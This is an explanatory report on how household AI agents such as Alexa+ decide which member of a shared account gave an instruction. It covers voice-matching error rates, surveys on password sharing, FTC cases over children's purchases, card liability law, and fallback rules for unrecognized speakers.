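# Identifying which household member is behind a shared login before an AI agent acts

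## What a shared login leaves unknown

A household AI agent is a program that takes spoken or typed instructions in ordinary language and carries them out through the services connected to an account. It can place an order, book a table, send a message or lock a door. The account and its payment card are usually in one person's name, but several people may use the account. Attribution means deciding which of them gave an instruction, and misattribution means crediting it to the wrong person.

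In an invented household, the account holder, Ana, lives with her partner Ben, their 16-year-old daughter Mia, who sounds a lot like Ana, and their 8-year-old son Leo. Dana, a carer, visits during the week. One afternoon, somebody in the kitchen tells the smart speaker, "order the same headphones again."

Suppose the smart speaker cannot tell voices apart. The account's log then holds the words, the time, the device name and the account name. The order history holds three pairs of headphones: a $280 pair that Ana wears on trains, a $60 pair that Mia wears everywhere, and a children's pair for Leo. Neither record identifies who spoke, so nobody can tell what "the same" refers to. If Mia said it, it most likely refers to the $60 pair, but if Dana did, it may refer to something she bought on her own account. The agent can therefore order the wrong item even in a family where nobody would mind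 the purchase.

### Who spoke, and who may

Ana is signed in to the account because she typed her password on the day she set up the speaker. That was authentication, which means checking a claim to be a particular person. It showed who she was at that moment, but it can't show who is speaking in her kitchen two years later. She would authenticate again if the agent sent a prompt to her phone and she answered it with a fingerprint or a passkey (a cryptographic key that is stored on a device and that its owner unlocks with a finger, a face or a PIN).

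In identification, the speaker hasn't said who they are, so the system has to pick one of the people it knows or decide that the speaker is none of them.

Authorization is whether a given person may have a given action done. Even if the system correctly identifies Mia, the order may not be allowed, because Ana may let Mia reorder anything under $50, or nothing at all. If everyone in the room may switch on the lights, the agent doesn't need to identify who asked.

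Attribution can draw on identification, on authentication, or on weaker evidence such as whose phone sent the request. It can also happen after the purchase, as when Ana reads through the orders on Sunday evening and tries to work out who placed them. She has less evidence by then than the speaker had at the time.

### The errors and how to count them

Suppose Ana, Ben and Mia have enrolled, so the system has their voices on record. Leo and Dana have not, so both count as guests, although Leo lives in the household. The system can make three kinds of mistake. It can choose the wrong member, as when Mia orders headphones and the system records the order as Ana's. It can mistake a guest for a member, as when Dana places the order and the system records it as Ana's. Or it can fail to recognize a member, as when Ana has a cold and the system treats her as a guest.

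A false accept happens when the system takes one person for another who is enrolled, and a false reject happens when it fails to recognize an enrolled member. The mix-up between Mia and Ana is strictly both, since the system accepted Mia as Ana and failed to recognize Mia, who was also enrolled. An evaluation that tests each member's record separately will count that one mistake twice.

Behind these errors there is usually a score. The system compares a new recording with a stored one, computes how similar they are, and treats the match as good enough if the score passes a threshold. Imagine that Ana makes 100 requests and Mia makes 100, and that the system compares every one of them with Ana's record alone, scoring each from 0 to 100. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

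| Threshold | Ana's requests that fail to match (false rejects) | Mia's requests that pass as Ana's (false accepts) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| 60 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| 70 | 24 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

A higher threshold blocks more of Mia's requests but also turns away more of Ana's. At 60, both error rates are 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. Researchers like it because it summarizes a system's performance in one number. A system doesn't have to run at that setting, though, and a family worried about purchases may well prefer 70.

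The equal error rate is easy to misread because it depends on the people being told apart as well as on the system. If Ben, whose voice is nothing like Ana's, replaced Mia, the false accepts at a threshold of 60 might drop from 10 to none with the same software. The equal error rate also differs from the chance that an order credited to Ana came from someone else, which depends in part on how often each person uses the speaker. At a threshold of 60, if Ana and Mia make 100 requests each, the system credits Ana with 90 of her own and 10 of Mia's, so one in ten is wrong. If Mia makes 300 requests to Ana's 100, the error rates stay the same, but the system credits Ana with 90 of her own and 30 of Mia's, so one in four is wrong.

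Error rates estimated from few trials are also imprecise. With ten false accepts in 100 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 17%.

### How common sharing is

The best figures on couples are getting old. They come from Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age*, which used a nationally representative survey of 4,860 US adults from October 2019. Among those who were married, living with a partner or in a committed relationship, 75% had given their partner their phone password, 62% their email password and 42% a social media password. Phone password sharing was more common among couples who lived together, at 79% for married people compared with 58% for those in a committed relationship who lived apart.

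Newer polls tend to come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. ExpressVPN's *81% have shared passwords with romantic partners* reports on a poll of 2,000 people in relationships in the US, and its figure is roughly in line with Pew's. For its more recent *1 in 5 football fans admit to sharing passwords* (2026), the company asked 6,000 football fans in six countries a much narrower question, whether they had shared a password so that someone else could watch sports. About one in five had. Among American fans, the share ranged from 35% of those aged 18 to 29 to 2% of those aged 62 to 80.

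*Understanding How People Share Passwords* (Moh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed source on what people share and how. It reports a survey of 300 US adults in early 2023. All of them shared at least one account, so the percentages describe sharers, not the general public. Of the respondents, 91% shared a streaming account, 42% a shopping account and 10.7% a financial one. The typical shared account had two users besides the respondent. Nearly half of the accounts that respondents described in detail began as one person's private account, and two thirds of those kept the same password when sharing began. Twenty respondents did not know exactly how many people could access at least one of their accounts.

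Moh and colleagues counted an account as shared only if people had exchanged a password. Nobody ever told Leo the password to the speaker in Ana's kitchen, but Ana signed in once, and anyone within earshot has been able to use it since. Surveys of password sharing miss this kind of use, so they probably understate how many people can give instructions through one account.

Figures on device ownership give a rough idea of the scale. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 have a smart speaker. The research firm Parks Associates estimates that half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display, according to Advanced Television's *AI redefining the smart speaker market* (2026), which gives no sample size. The first figure is a share of adults and the second a share of households,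 and only the second includes displays. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026 summary report* (2026), which follows a small group of children in the UK, describes a shift from shared devices and family viewing towards personal devices in bedrooms, perhaps partly because the children have grown older. A tablet that only Mia uses makes attribution easier, but it doesn't help identify who is speaking to the kitchen speaker.

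About half of US adults use an AI chatbot, and a quarter do so daily, Gottfried and colleagues found, but their survey does not report what share use someone else's account. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 245 adults in Korea who share a chatbot account, mostly for ChatGPT. Forty-five percent shared with family, 26% with friends and 23% with coworkers. About a fifth did not know how many others used the account. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and university communities, so the results can't be used to estimate how common sharing is. The study also left out minors. Thirty of the 36 people the team interviewed admitted opening other users' chats.

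In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a Saudi study, many parents described sharing a ChatGPT account with their children. The study criticizes Saudi data protection law for presupposing one user per account, and adds that sharing made it less clear who in the family was accountable.

People share accounts for ordinary reasons. Some want to save money. One owner whom Song and colleagues interviewed offered to share after a friend balked at $20 a month. Others find it convenient, like the participant in the same study who typed the password into her husband's phone. Couples treat a shared password as a sign of trust. Some sharing is a form of care. A respondent to Moh and colleagues chose a very basic password so that grandparents could manage it, and the Saudi parents shared their accounts partly to keep an eye on what their children asked.

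People sometimes keep sharing an account after their reason for sharing it ends. The dating app Hily polled 4,500 young US daters, and The Spokesman-Review's *1 in 3 keep using ex's streaming accounts after breakup, study shows* reports that 65% of those who had shared a streaming service with a partner kept using it after the breakup. (The headline's lower figure may refer to all daters.) This is another company's poll and should carry little weight, but it is a reminder that an account's users may not all live in the same household.

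### What household agents can do

For years, families mainly asked smart speakers for songs, timers and the weather. If the speaker misidentified Mia as Ana, Ana got some odd music recommendations. Families now ask for a much wider range of things.

The clearest example is Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It became free for all US Prime members in February 2026, and MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members* (2026) lists takeout orders, restaurant reservations, rides and home repairs among the things it can arrange. Amazon's announcement (2025, updated July 2026) describes an agent that finds a repair service for a broken oven on the web, signs in, arranges the visit and reports back, all without supervision. According to the same announcement, Alexa+ has access to the customer's past purchases,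 delivery address and preferred payment method, so the only thing it lacks to order the headphones is the name of the person asking.

AI agents have advanced furthest in shopping. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, Amazon's shopping assistant has been able to reorder household staples and carry a conversation from the speaker to the phone app since May 2026. It can also buy an item unprompted once the price falls to a target the customer has set. An Amazon executive told Modern Retail that customers complete three times as many purchases on Alexa+ devices as they did with the older Alexa, but he gave no absolute number (*Amazon says customers make three times more purchases using Alexa+ on devices*, 2026). He also called the assistant "built for the whole household, not just one person".

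Alexa+ can also send emails and order gifts, as Business Today's *Amazon Alexa+ launches in India with AI powered features* reports, and it can use voice and visual ID to recognize household members, so Amazon clearly sees the need to identify who is making a request. In an example from BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, a user needs only a spoken request to set up a routine that locks the front door every night.

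Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, opened to the whole family, including children, in June 2026, according to Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Just Got Massive Updates* (2026). Since November, other companies' AI agents have been able to create and change automations in Google Home, although Google still blocks sensitive security actions, according to *Gemini in Google Home wordt slimmer* from the Dutch site ID.nl.

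None of this works every time. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports complaints from early users about lag, mishearing and faulty memory, and advises checking the assistant's work.

What a fact in the assistant's memory means depends on who stated it. In BGR's example, a parent mentions on a Tuesday that her daughter is allergic to peanuts and on Friday asks for a bakery for the birthday cake. In a similar example from Amazon, the assistant plans a dinner around "your daughter" and "your partner". In Ana's house, "my partner" means Ben when Ana says it and Ana when Ben says it. If Mia tells the kitchen speaker that she has stopped eating meat, and the system files this under Ana, the dinner suggestions will be wrong for both of them until somebody checks what it has stored.

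## What happens when an instruction is credited to the wrong person

Crediting a dinner suggestion to the wrong family member does little harm. Misattributed purchases have cost some families thousands of dollars, and they are the best-documented harm because regulators and courts had to decide who should pay. Privacy breaches and errors in an agent's memory can do more damage, but they rarely result in a charge that someone can dispute.

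### Children who buy on a parent's account

In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over bills that children ran up in mobile apps. After a parent typed her Apple password to approve one purchase, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes without it. The FTC alleged that Apple did not tell parents this. One parent reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a single game, according to TechRadar's *Apple settles with government over kids in-app purchases, whines a little*.

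A complaint against Google, summarized by the FTC (2014), alleged that the company at first asked for no password, so a child could buy things by tapping through pop-up boxes. In 2012 Google began asking for one, but according to the complaint, the box gave no information about the charge, and entering the password allowed further purchases without it for 30 minutes. Google employees allegedly called the problem "family fraud" and described it as a leading source of refund requests.

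In both cases the account holder authenticated, and the company then attributed everything that happened in the next 15 or 30 minutes to her. The speaker in Ana's kitchen works in much the same way, except that Ana signed in two years ago.

Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon fought its case and lost. Fortune (2016) reported that the unauthorized charges came to an estimated $86 million, but the judge rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum and told Amazon to set up a claims process for parents. According to the FTC, Amazon eventually made more than $70 million in refunds available for purchases between November 2011 and May 2016.

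The largest sum came from Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, which the FTC ordered to pay $245 million. In June 2025 the FTC sent out 969,173 payments from this case, averaging about $130. But some of the money went to players who had bought things by accident because of confusing buttons, so the total doesn't measure how much children spent. The other figures are imperfect too, because a negotiated minimum can differ from the actual loss and many parents may never have claimed what Amazon offered.

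No comparable public case of a child buying through an AI agent appears to exist yet, but the conditions for one do. Voice purchasing is on by default, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Purchases inside voice apps for children need a parent's approval unless the parent changes the setting, and the children's version of Alexa blocks all voice purchases. Leo gets the children's version if Ana turns it on for the whole device or creates a voice ID for him. She has done neither, so he gets the adult settings when he talks to the kitchen speaker.

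A 2026 incident shows that more than money can depend on this. A mother reported that Alexa had interrupted her four-year-old's story to ask what the girl was wearing and whether it could see her pants. Amazon blamed a camera feature that had misfired, and said that the camera never turned on because a child profile was in use, according to Hindustan Times' *Mom accuses Amazon’s Alexa of asking her 4-year-old daughter*. If Amazon's account is right, the safeguard worked only because the system had a child profile to go by. (The mother replied that Alexa should not have asked the question with or without one.)

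### Private information that reaches a relative

Suppose Ana asks the speaker to remember the date of her biopsy. Alexa+ can save this as a note, and Amazon warns that such notes "may be accessible to anyone using your Alexa-enabled devices." Mia could learn of the biopsy by asking what is happening on Thursday. This can happen even if the system doesn't mistake her for Ana, because it may answer without checking who is asking.

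The account holder can also learn what other people asked. Amazon keeps recordings, transcripts and Alexa's answers in the account's history unless someone deletes them. If Mia asks the kitchen speaker about pregnancy tests, Ana can later play back the question in Mia's voice. The same history stores recordings of Dana, who may never have seen the settings.

The more material an agent can access, the more it can reveal to the wrong person. Alexa draws on notes, calendars, emails and shared documents to answer questions. In Amazon's example, a question about Italian food may bring up a meatball recipe from an earlier attachment. The same process could reveal a hospital letter, or tell Ana about the necklace Ben bought for her birthday when she asks about deliveries.

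It is hard to say how often any of this happens. The nearest evidence is the Korean study of shared chatbot accounts, where most interviewees admitted opening other people's chats. They did so deliberately, though, and there seems to be no good count of cases where an assistant exposes information to someone who wasn't looking for it, such as by reading out the wrong person's appointment.

### Partners and former partners

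*A Stalker's Paradise* (Diana Freed and colleagues, 2018), a qualitative study with 89 participants, describes how abusive partners use technology to monitor, impersonate and threaten people. Many of the attacks were technically simple. Often the abuser already had access to the victim's account or device and used the same menus as any other user, so a password check would not have detected them.

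Connected homes also let abusers control physical devices. In 2018 Nellie Bowles of The New York Times reported on abuse through thermostats, locks and lights, based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman said that the code on her front door changed every day and she could not work out why. Interviews like these show that the abuse occurs and how people carry it out, but not how common it is.

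A household agent would make a shared login easier to abuse. If Ben had moved out and kept the password, he could ask the agent to summarize Ana's week instead of searching her calendar and email himself, and he could have it send a message in her name. The account's records would credit both requests to Ana. The poll on former partners' streaming accounts suggests that breakups do not reliably end shared access.

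Better attribution would help Ana, but it could hurt a woman whose abuser is the account holder. If the history labels every request with the speaker's name, he could see that she had asked for the number of a women's shelter. Requiring a fingerprint also gives little protection against someone who can force her to supply it. Designers who assume that the account holder is the person to protect will fail the victims in these households.

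### Mixed-up memory, false records and refusals

An agent that remembers preferences can repeat one misattribution for months. In Amazon's example, a customer mentions liking Thai food, and Alexa may consider that when the customer later asks for a restaurant. If Ben said it and the system filed it under Ana, she may never find out why Alexa keeps suggesting Thai restaurants. Deleting the recording may not help, since Amazon can keep remembered preferences after the recording is gone. Alexa+ may also share relevant details with outside developers whose services the family uses, so the error can spread to other companies.

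Mix-ups can start within one conversation. Alexa+ turns on a mode that lets people ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word, the name that activates the device. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may detect a follow-up when the user has turned to talk to someone else in the room. Suppose Ana asks about flights to Lisbon, and then Ben tells Mia that he'd rather stay home this year. An agent that assumes Ana is still talking will record Ben's preference as hers.

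A false record can do harm even if the agent takes no action. If the history wrongly shows Dana asking where Ana keeps her jewelry, Dana could lose her job, and she has no access to the recording that would clear her. Without voice matching, the history would show only that someone had asked, and the family would know that it couldn't tell who. A name that the system attached with 80% confidence looks the same as one it attached with 99% confidence, unless the record includes the confidence.

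Refusals are easier to notice, because the person refused is there when it happens. Ana, for example, has a cold and can't get the speaker to read her messages. Amazon deletes a voice ID after 18 months without a match, so the speaker may treat a daughter back from two years abroad as a guest in her parents' home. These failures are mostly annoying, but they most affect people whom the system recognizes poorly, and they give the family a reason to switch the checks off.

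### Who pays when the wrong person buys

US law has separate rules for credit cards and debit cards, and neither set simply asks who placed the order.

Regulation Z covers credit cards. Its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines use of a card as "unauthorized" only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is real permission. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads someone else to reasonably believe there was permission. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and nothing if someone without authority ordered online using only the details printed on the card. But if she gave a family member the card and permission to use it, and that person exceeded that permission, she owes the whole amount unless she had already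 told the issuer that the person could no longer use it.

Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a bank account. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* mentions only actual authority in defining an unauthorized transfer. But it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the means of access, such as a card or code, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. The official comment gives a family member as an example and makes the consumer "fully liable" when that person exceeds the authority given.

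If the transfer does count as unauthorized, what Ana owes depends on how quickly she reports it. CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her liability to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and to $500 if she takes longer. If a statement shows an unauthorized transfer and she doesn't report it within 60 days, her liability for later transfers has no limit. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote the PIN on the card.

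The closest precedent for Mia's case is *Carrie Grube v. Amazon.com, Inc., et al* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Grube bought two Amazon tablets for her children, aged nine and five, and linked her credit card to the account. She set a purchase password on each tablet and didn't share either password, although her son's was his birthday. She later found $2,574.87 in charges for 72 in-app purchases, most of them in a basketball app and a wrestling app. She could think of nobody but her son who might have made them. Amazon had emailed a confirmation of every purchase to an address she no longer used.

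The card issuer investigated Grube's claim three times and refused it each time, and the court sided with the issuer. Grube had linked the card, knew the tablets could make purchases, and gave them to her children voluntarily. That was enough to give the buyer apparent authority, so the court did not have to establish that the buyer was her son.

Her claims against Amazon failed as well. In the FTC's case, Amazon had also argued that the children had actual or apparent authority, according to an order of the U.S. District Court in Seattle, and it lost. But the Seattle court found Amazon's billing unlawful only up to June 2014, when the company introduced a clearer prompt at the first purchase. Grube bought her tablets after that, and the better safeguards made it harder for her to blame the company. (Her purchases did fall within the period of Amazon's later refund offer, so she may have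 had another way to get her money back.)

Suppose that Mia gets the agent to buy a $400 games console with Ana's card. Ana should first try to cancel or return it, which needs no legal argument. Sales of digital content are normally final, but Amazon accepts refund requests for accidental purchases through Alexa within seven days. The table shows what Ana might legally owe if she can't get her money back this way, assuming that she reports the purchase promptly and gets no benefit from the console.

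| How Mia was able to buy | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gave her access and let her buy things under $50 | $400 | $400 |
| Ana never let her buy, but left the speaker signed in with voice purchasing on | Probably $400 if a court follows *Grube*; otherwise $50 at most | $400 if leaving the speaker signed in counts as furnishing access; otherwise $50 at most |
| She took the card from Ana's bag and typed its details into a website | $0 | $50 at most |

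Many shared households fall in the middle row, where the law is least certain. *Grube* is one trial court's decision about tablets that a mother handed to her children. Ana could argue that she never handed the speaker to Mia, and that she did not know voice purchasing was on, since Amazon turns it on by default. The issuer would answer that she put the speaker in a room everyone uses. The issuer probably has the better argument, but a different court could disagree.

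In the first row, proof that Mia placed the order would not save Ana any money. But if Ana had already told the card issuer that Mia was not allowed to use the card, Ana's liability would depend on who placed the order.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it. Otherwise the payment provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear the first €50 or £35 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she was grossly negligent with her security details. The UK rules remove this liability for most online purchases, unless she acted fraudulently. Neither law has a special rule for relatives like the American one, so the dispute over Mia's console would be about whether Ana had consented, and Ana's decision to give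 Mia the password might well count against her.

Regulators have only begun to consider AI agents. The UK government consulted in July 2026 on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant would be liable under current rules. In the US, Chargeflow (2026), which sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on agents as of November.

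Banks have been quicker to take a position. In a white paper, CBA, the US trade group for consumer banks, compares an agent to a person who has been given a card and concludes that consumers may be liable for the agent's mistakes. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports similar warnings from banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING. The banks have an obvious interest in this reading, but it follows the existing text on family members quite closely.

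Nearly all of this discussion imagines one user whose agent misunderstands them. Families face an earlier problem, because the agent may understand a request perfectly but be wrong about who made it. Visa comes closest to addressing this by requiring companies that provide agent payments to verify and authenticate the user's instruction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's overview. How much this helps a family depends on whether an old login would satisfy the requirement. The head of an identity verification company points out in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026) that once a customer has logged in, a retailer will assume every later order is theirs.

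### Ranking the household's actions

A consequential action is one that spends money, discloses private information, affects safety or is hard to undo. Price alone is a poor guide to whether an action is consequential. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant now handles over 100 kinds of task, and many of them, such as changing where a driver leaves a package, cost nothing in themselves.

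The ranking below runs from least to most harmful if the agent misidentifies who is asking. It is a judgment about Ana's household, and another family might reasonably choose a different order.

| Action | Likely loss | Can the family undo it? | Who else is affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song or switch on a light | Almost none | Yes, at once | Anyone in the room |
| Save a food preference | Poor suggestions, possibly for months | Yes, once someone notices | The person it is filed under |
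| Change delivery instructions | A lost package | Only before the delivery | Whoever ordered the package |
| Reorder the $60 headphones | $60 | Usually, by returning them | Ana, who pays |
| Buy $400 of digital content | $400 | Perhaps, within seven days | Ana, who pays |
| Send an email in Ana's name | From embarrassment to a lost job | No | Ana and the recipient |
| Read out Ana's messages or health notes | Loss of privacy, and danger if a partner is abusive | No | Ana and anyone the messages mention |
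| Unlock the front door | Theft or injury | The lock, but not what follows | Everyone at home |

Disclosure ranks above the $400 purchase because a purchase has a known maximum cost and some chance of a refund, whereas Mia can't unlearn what she has heard about the biopsy. The ranking assumes that people make one request at a time, so the separate rows understate the harm when someone changes the delivery instructions and then orders a $280 pair of headphones.

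Calls for help are an exception to the ranking, because refusing one is far more dangerous than accepting one from the wrong person. Amazon's paid emergency service lets anyone in the household call a trained agent by voice, and asks anyone who calls by accident to tell the agent. If Leo finds Ana unconscious, he should be able to call for help even though he never enrolled.

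## What passwords, open sessions and device profiles show

When somebody in Ana's kitchen asks for headphones, the system already has some evidence about who it might be. Someone once typed a password, and the session has stayed open since. The request comes from a particular device, perhaps under a particular profile, and a familiar phone or watch may be within range. A company can check all of this cheaply and without recording anyone's voice, but most of it only narrows the speaker down to someone in the household.

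### The password

A correct password shows that whoever entered it either knew it or was using a device that had stored it. If only Ana knows the password, a correct entry is good evidence that she signed in. If Ben and Mia know it too, a correct entry makes a stranger unlikely but doesn't show which of the three signed in.

In many families, several people know the password. The most detailed account comes from Matthews, Liao and colleagues' *She'll just grab any device that's closer* (2016). The team, all at Google, surveyed 99 US households about their devices in 2014, had 25 people keep a diary of device sharing for 21 days, and interviewed 24 of them. Interviewees from six households described common passwords that everyone at home knew. One thought every family has a couple of passwords, so a guess will probably be right.

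People also reuse passwords, which lets relatives into accounts that nobody meant to share. Of the 843 shared accounts in the survey by Moh and colleagues, 287 had a password that was also used elsewhere, including 183 whose password was also used for a personal account. So if Ana tells Mia the streaming password and uses the same one for shopping, Mia can sign in to a shopping account that Ana thinks of as hers alone, and the retailer has no way of knowing that she can.

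### The open session

Most of the time nobody types a password, because apps and browsers keep people signed in. An open session, like the one on Ana's kitchen speaker, proves only that somebody once signed in on that device, and it becomes weaker evidence of who is using the device each time a different person takes over.

Matthews and colleagues sorted 228 stories from their interviews into six types of sharing. In one type, accidental sharing, someone got into another person's account without the owner intending it. Only 21 stories were of this type, but 10 of the 24 interviewees told at least one. Most began with ordinary borrowing or joint use of a device on which the owner was still signed in. In 57% of these stories, the interviewee didn't fully trust the person who got in.

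One mother shared a laptop with her teenage daughter. Each had her own Google account, but they sometimes browsed in whichever one was open. The mother also kept a password manager on the laptop, so her daughter could have got into her bank account. Even a freshly entered password on that laptop is weak evidence of who is using it, since the password manager can fill it in for either of them.

An AI agent may have open sessions on other websites in addition to the session that the user sees. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's agent has been able to carry out tasks on some websites that require a login, and the user may stay signed in there for later tasks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Suppose Ana signs in to a clothing store this way, and Mia uses Ana's ChatGPT account the next day. Unless she is prompted to sign in again, Mia can have the agent shop there without knowing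 the store's password. She may not realize that the order will go through Ana's store account.

### The device

A request from Ana's phone is better evidence that Ana is asking than a request from the kitchen speaker, because she carries the phone and everyone uses the speaker. Companies can make the phone hard to fake by storing a secret key on it during setup, a technique called device binding. The key proves which phone sent the request, but not who was holding it.

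People share their phones more often than they think. In their three-week diary study, Matthews and colleagues prompted participants three times a day and collected 591 instances of device sharing, with a median of 14 per person. On average, phones accounted for 42% of the instances, computers for 40.5% and tablets for 17.5%, although the households owned fewer phones than computers. This surprised several participants, who had thought of their phones as personal.

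The researchers chose diary keepers who had already reported sharing a device at least once a month, so the figure of 14 is probably too high for an average household. The fieldwork is also twelve years old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with phones that unlock by face. *Did You Just Purchase a Butt Head on Amazon?* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2020) is the nearest successor. It followed 14 people in couples for a 30-day diary study, but counted how often they used shared accounts, not shared devices. Participants used a shared account at least once every two days on average.

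Most borrowing is innocent, such as when a child's tablet has run out of battery or a wife prefers the camera on her husband's phone. In 60% of the borrowing stories that Matthews and colleagues heard, the owner trusted the borrower with full access and didn't supervise. A borrower with that access could also use an agent on the phone.

Hand-me-down devices are worse, because the mistake can last for years. Five of the 24 interviewees had passed a device on, usually to a child, without removing their own accounts. One father's old iPad was still signed in to his work account, and his son's YouTube viewing showed up on all the father's other devices. If Leo's tablet used to be Ana's, his requests may appear to the agent to come from one of Ana's personal devices. That is more misleading than a request from the kitchen speaker, which everyone knows is shared.

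### The profile

A profile is a part of an account with its own name, history and recommendations. Picking one amounts to claiming to be the person it belongs to, and services often don't check whether this is true.

People who share a streaming account don't always stick to their own profiles. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!*, surveyed 160 users in South Korea and interviewed 31 people who shared 13 accounts. On nine of those accounts, at least one person was using somebody else's profile. The most crowded account had five profile holders and at least 16 users. Anyone with the login could open the other profiles and change the settings, but couldn't see the payment information. Many of the interviewees split the cost with acquaintances or strangers, so profiles would probably match users more closely in a family living together.

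The person using a browser profile isn't always its owner. One family in the study by Matthews and colleagues had set up profiles on two shared computers. They mostly used their own, but sometimes forgot to log out and then used each other's. Earlier research that the team reviewed found that families often didn't use the profiles they had set up, though they meant to, because switching took too much time and effort. There seems to be no good estimate of what share of requests come from the wrong profile.

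Sometimes no single profile is right. In the diary study by Lin and colleagues, one man recorded 17 occasions when he watched Netflix with his partner, and both of them had chosen the show, whichever profile they used.

People who share a chatbot account have to improvise their profiles. In the Korean study of such accounts, Song and colleagues found that some co-users kept their chats in separate project folders. One interviewee noticed that a co-user began his prompts by introducing himself as a mathematics student, and started giving their own name and subject so that the answers would fit. An agent could use an introduction like this as a cue, but it wouldn't prove who is typing, because Mia can also type "I'm Ana".

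### A phone or watch nearby

A speaker or laptop can often detect a known phone or watch over Bluetooth or the home network. This proves only that the phone or watch is within range.

Checking for nearby phones may be most useful for ruling out people whose phones are missing. If Ana's phone is at her office at four in the afternoon, she probably isn't the person in the kitchen. The check is less useful in the evening, when Ana, Ben and Mia are all at home with their phones in range. Bluetooth passes through walls, and Ana's phone may be charging next to the speaker while she is upstairs in the bath.

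An unlocked phone is better evidence than one that is only nearby, provided that only its owner can unlock it. Pew's survey showed that this is often not true among couples. In about a quarter of the sharing stories that Matthews and colleagues collected, the owner used no screen lock, and owners who had a code usually told it to frequent borrowers. If Mia knows Ana's passcode, she may be able to approve a request on Ana's phone.

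A watch can be better evidence, because many models lock when taken off. An unlocked watch suggests that whoever unlocked it is still wearing it. But it shows only that Ana is close to the speaker, and the person talking may be Mia, standing next to her.

### When the system doesn't know who is asking

Some requests will match nobody on record. Leo and Dana never enrolled, and the system will sometimes fail to recognize Ben over the noise of the dishwasher. In these cases, the system needs a fallback rule for whose account handles the request.

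When a guest asks for music, Google's assistant uses the default music service of the first person who set up Voice Match, the company's voice recognition feature, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. Requests for shows, movies and YouTube videos work the same way.

Suppose the same rule governed purchases and Ana was the first to enroll. In one month the family and Dana place 20 orders through the speaker: eight by Ana, four by Ben, three by Mia, three by Leo and two by Dana. Even if the voice matching recognizes every enrolled member and never mistakes a guest for one, the rule assigns Leo's and Dana's five orders to Ana. So five of the 13 orders credited to her, or 38%, are not hers.

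The rule would also hide some errors. If the system failed to recognize Ana, her order would still go to Ana, so nobody would notice the failure. If it failed to recognize Ben, his order would also go to Ana, and the records would look the same as after a false accept.

Another part of Google's rule would cause trouble even when the system recognizes the speaker. If a member hasn't linked a music service, the assistant uses another member's. A shopping agent that followed the same rule would recognize Mia correctly, find that she has no card on file, and charge Ben's.

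Amazon's default for purchases is similar, since anyone who talks to the speaker can spend Ana's money. She can restrict orders to recognized voices and choose who may buy, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. But that setting doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, Prime Video and Alexa skills, which are the hardest to reverse because digital sales are normally final.

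Ana could also set a four-digit code for confirming purchases, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes. An older guide, Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices*, describes an option to require the code only when Alexa doesn't recognize the speaker. However, people say the code out loud, so anyone else in the kitchen can overhear it.

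The table applies four possible rules to the order for "the same headphones".

| Fallback rule | Dana asks | Ana asks, but the system doesn't recognize her |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first enrolled member's account | Ana pays, probably for the $280 pair | The right order, by luck |
| Answer questions but don't act | Dana hears a description of some headphones | Ana has to order on her phone |
| Refuse | No order | No order, and an annoyed account holder |
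| Ask for a code | An order, if Dana has overheard the code | An order, if Ana remembers it |

Private information also needs a fallback. With Voice Match on, Google Home gives personal results, such as calendar entries and notes, only to the person they belong to, and gives everyone else generic answers. If Voice Match is off but personal results are on, anyone who asks can hear them, according to Engadget's *How to turn on personal results on your Google Home*. Google explains that turning Voice Match off also turns personal results off, so a family is unlikely to expose personal results this way by changing one setting. Somebody has to turn them back on, but that person may only want to hear their own calendar again and may not think about who else will hear it.

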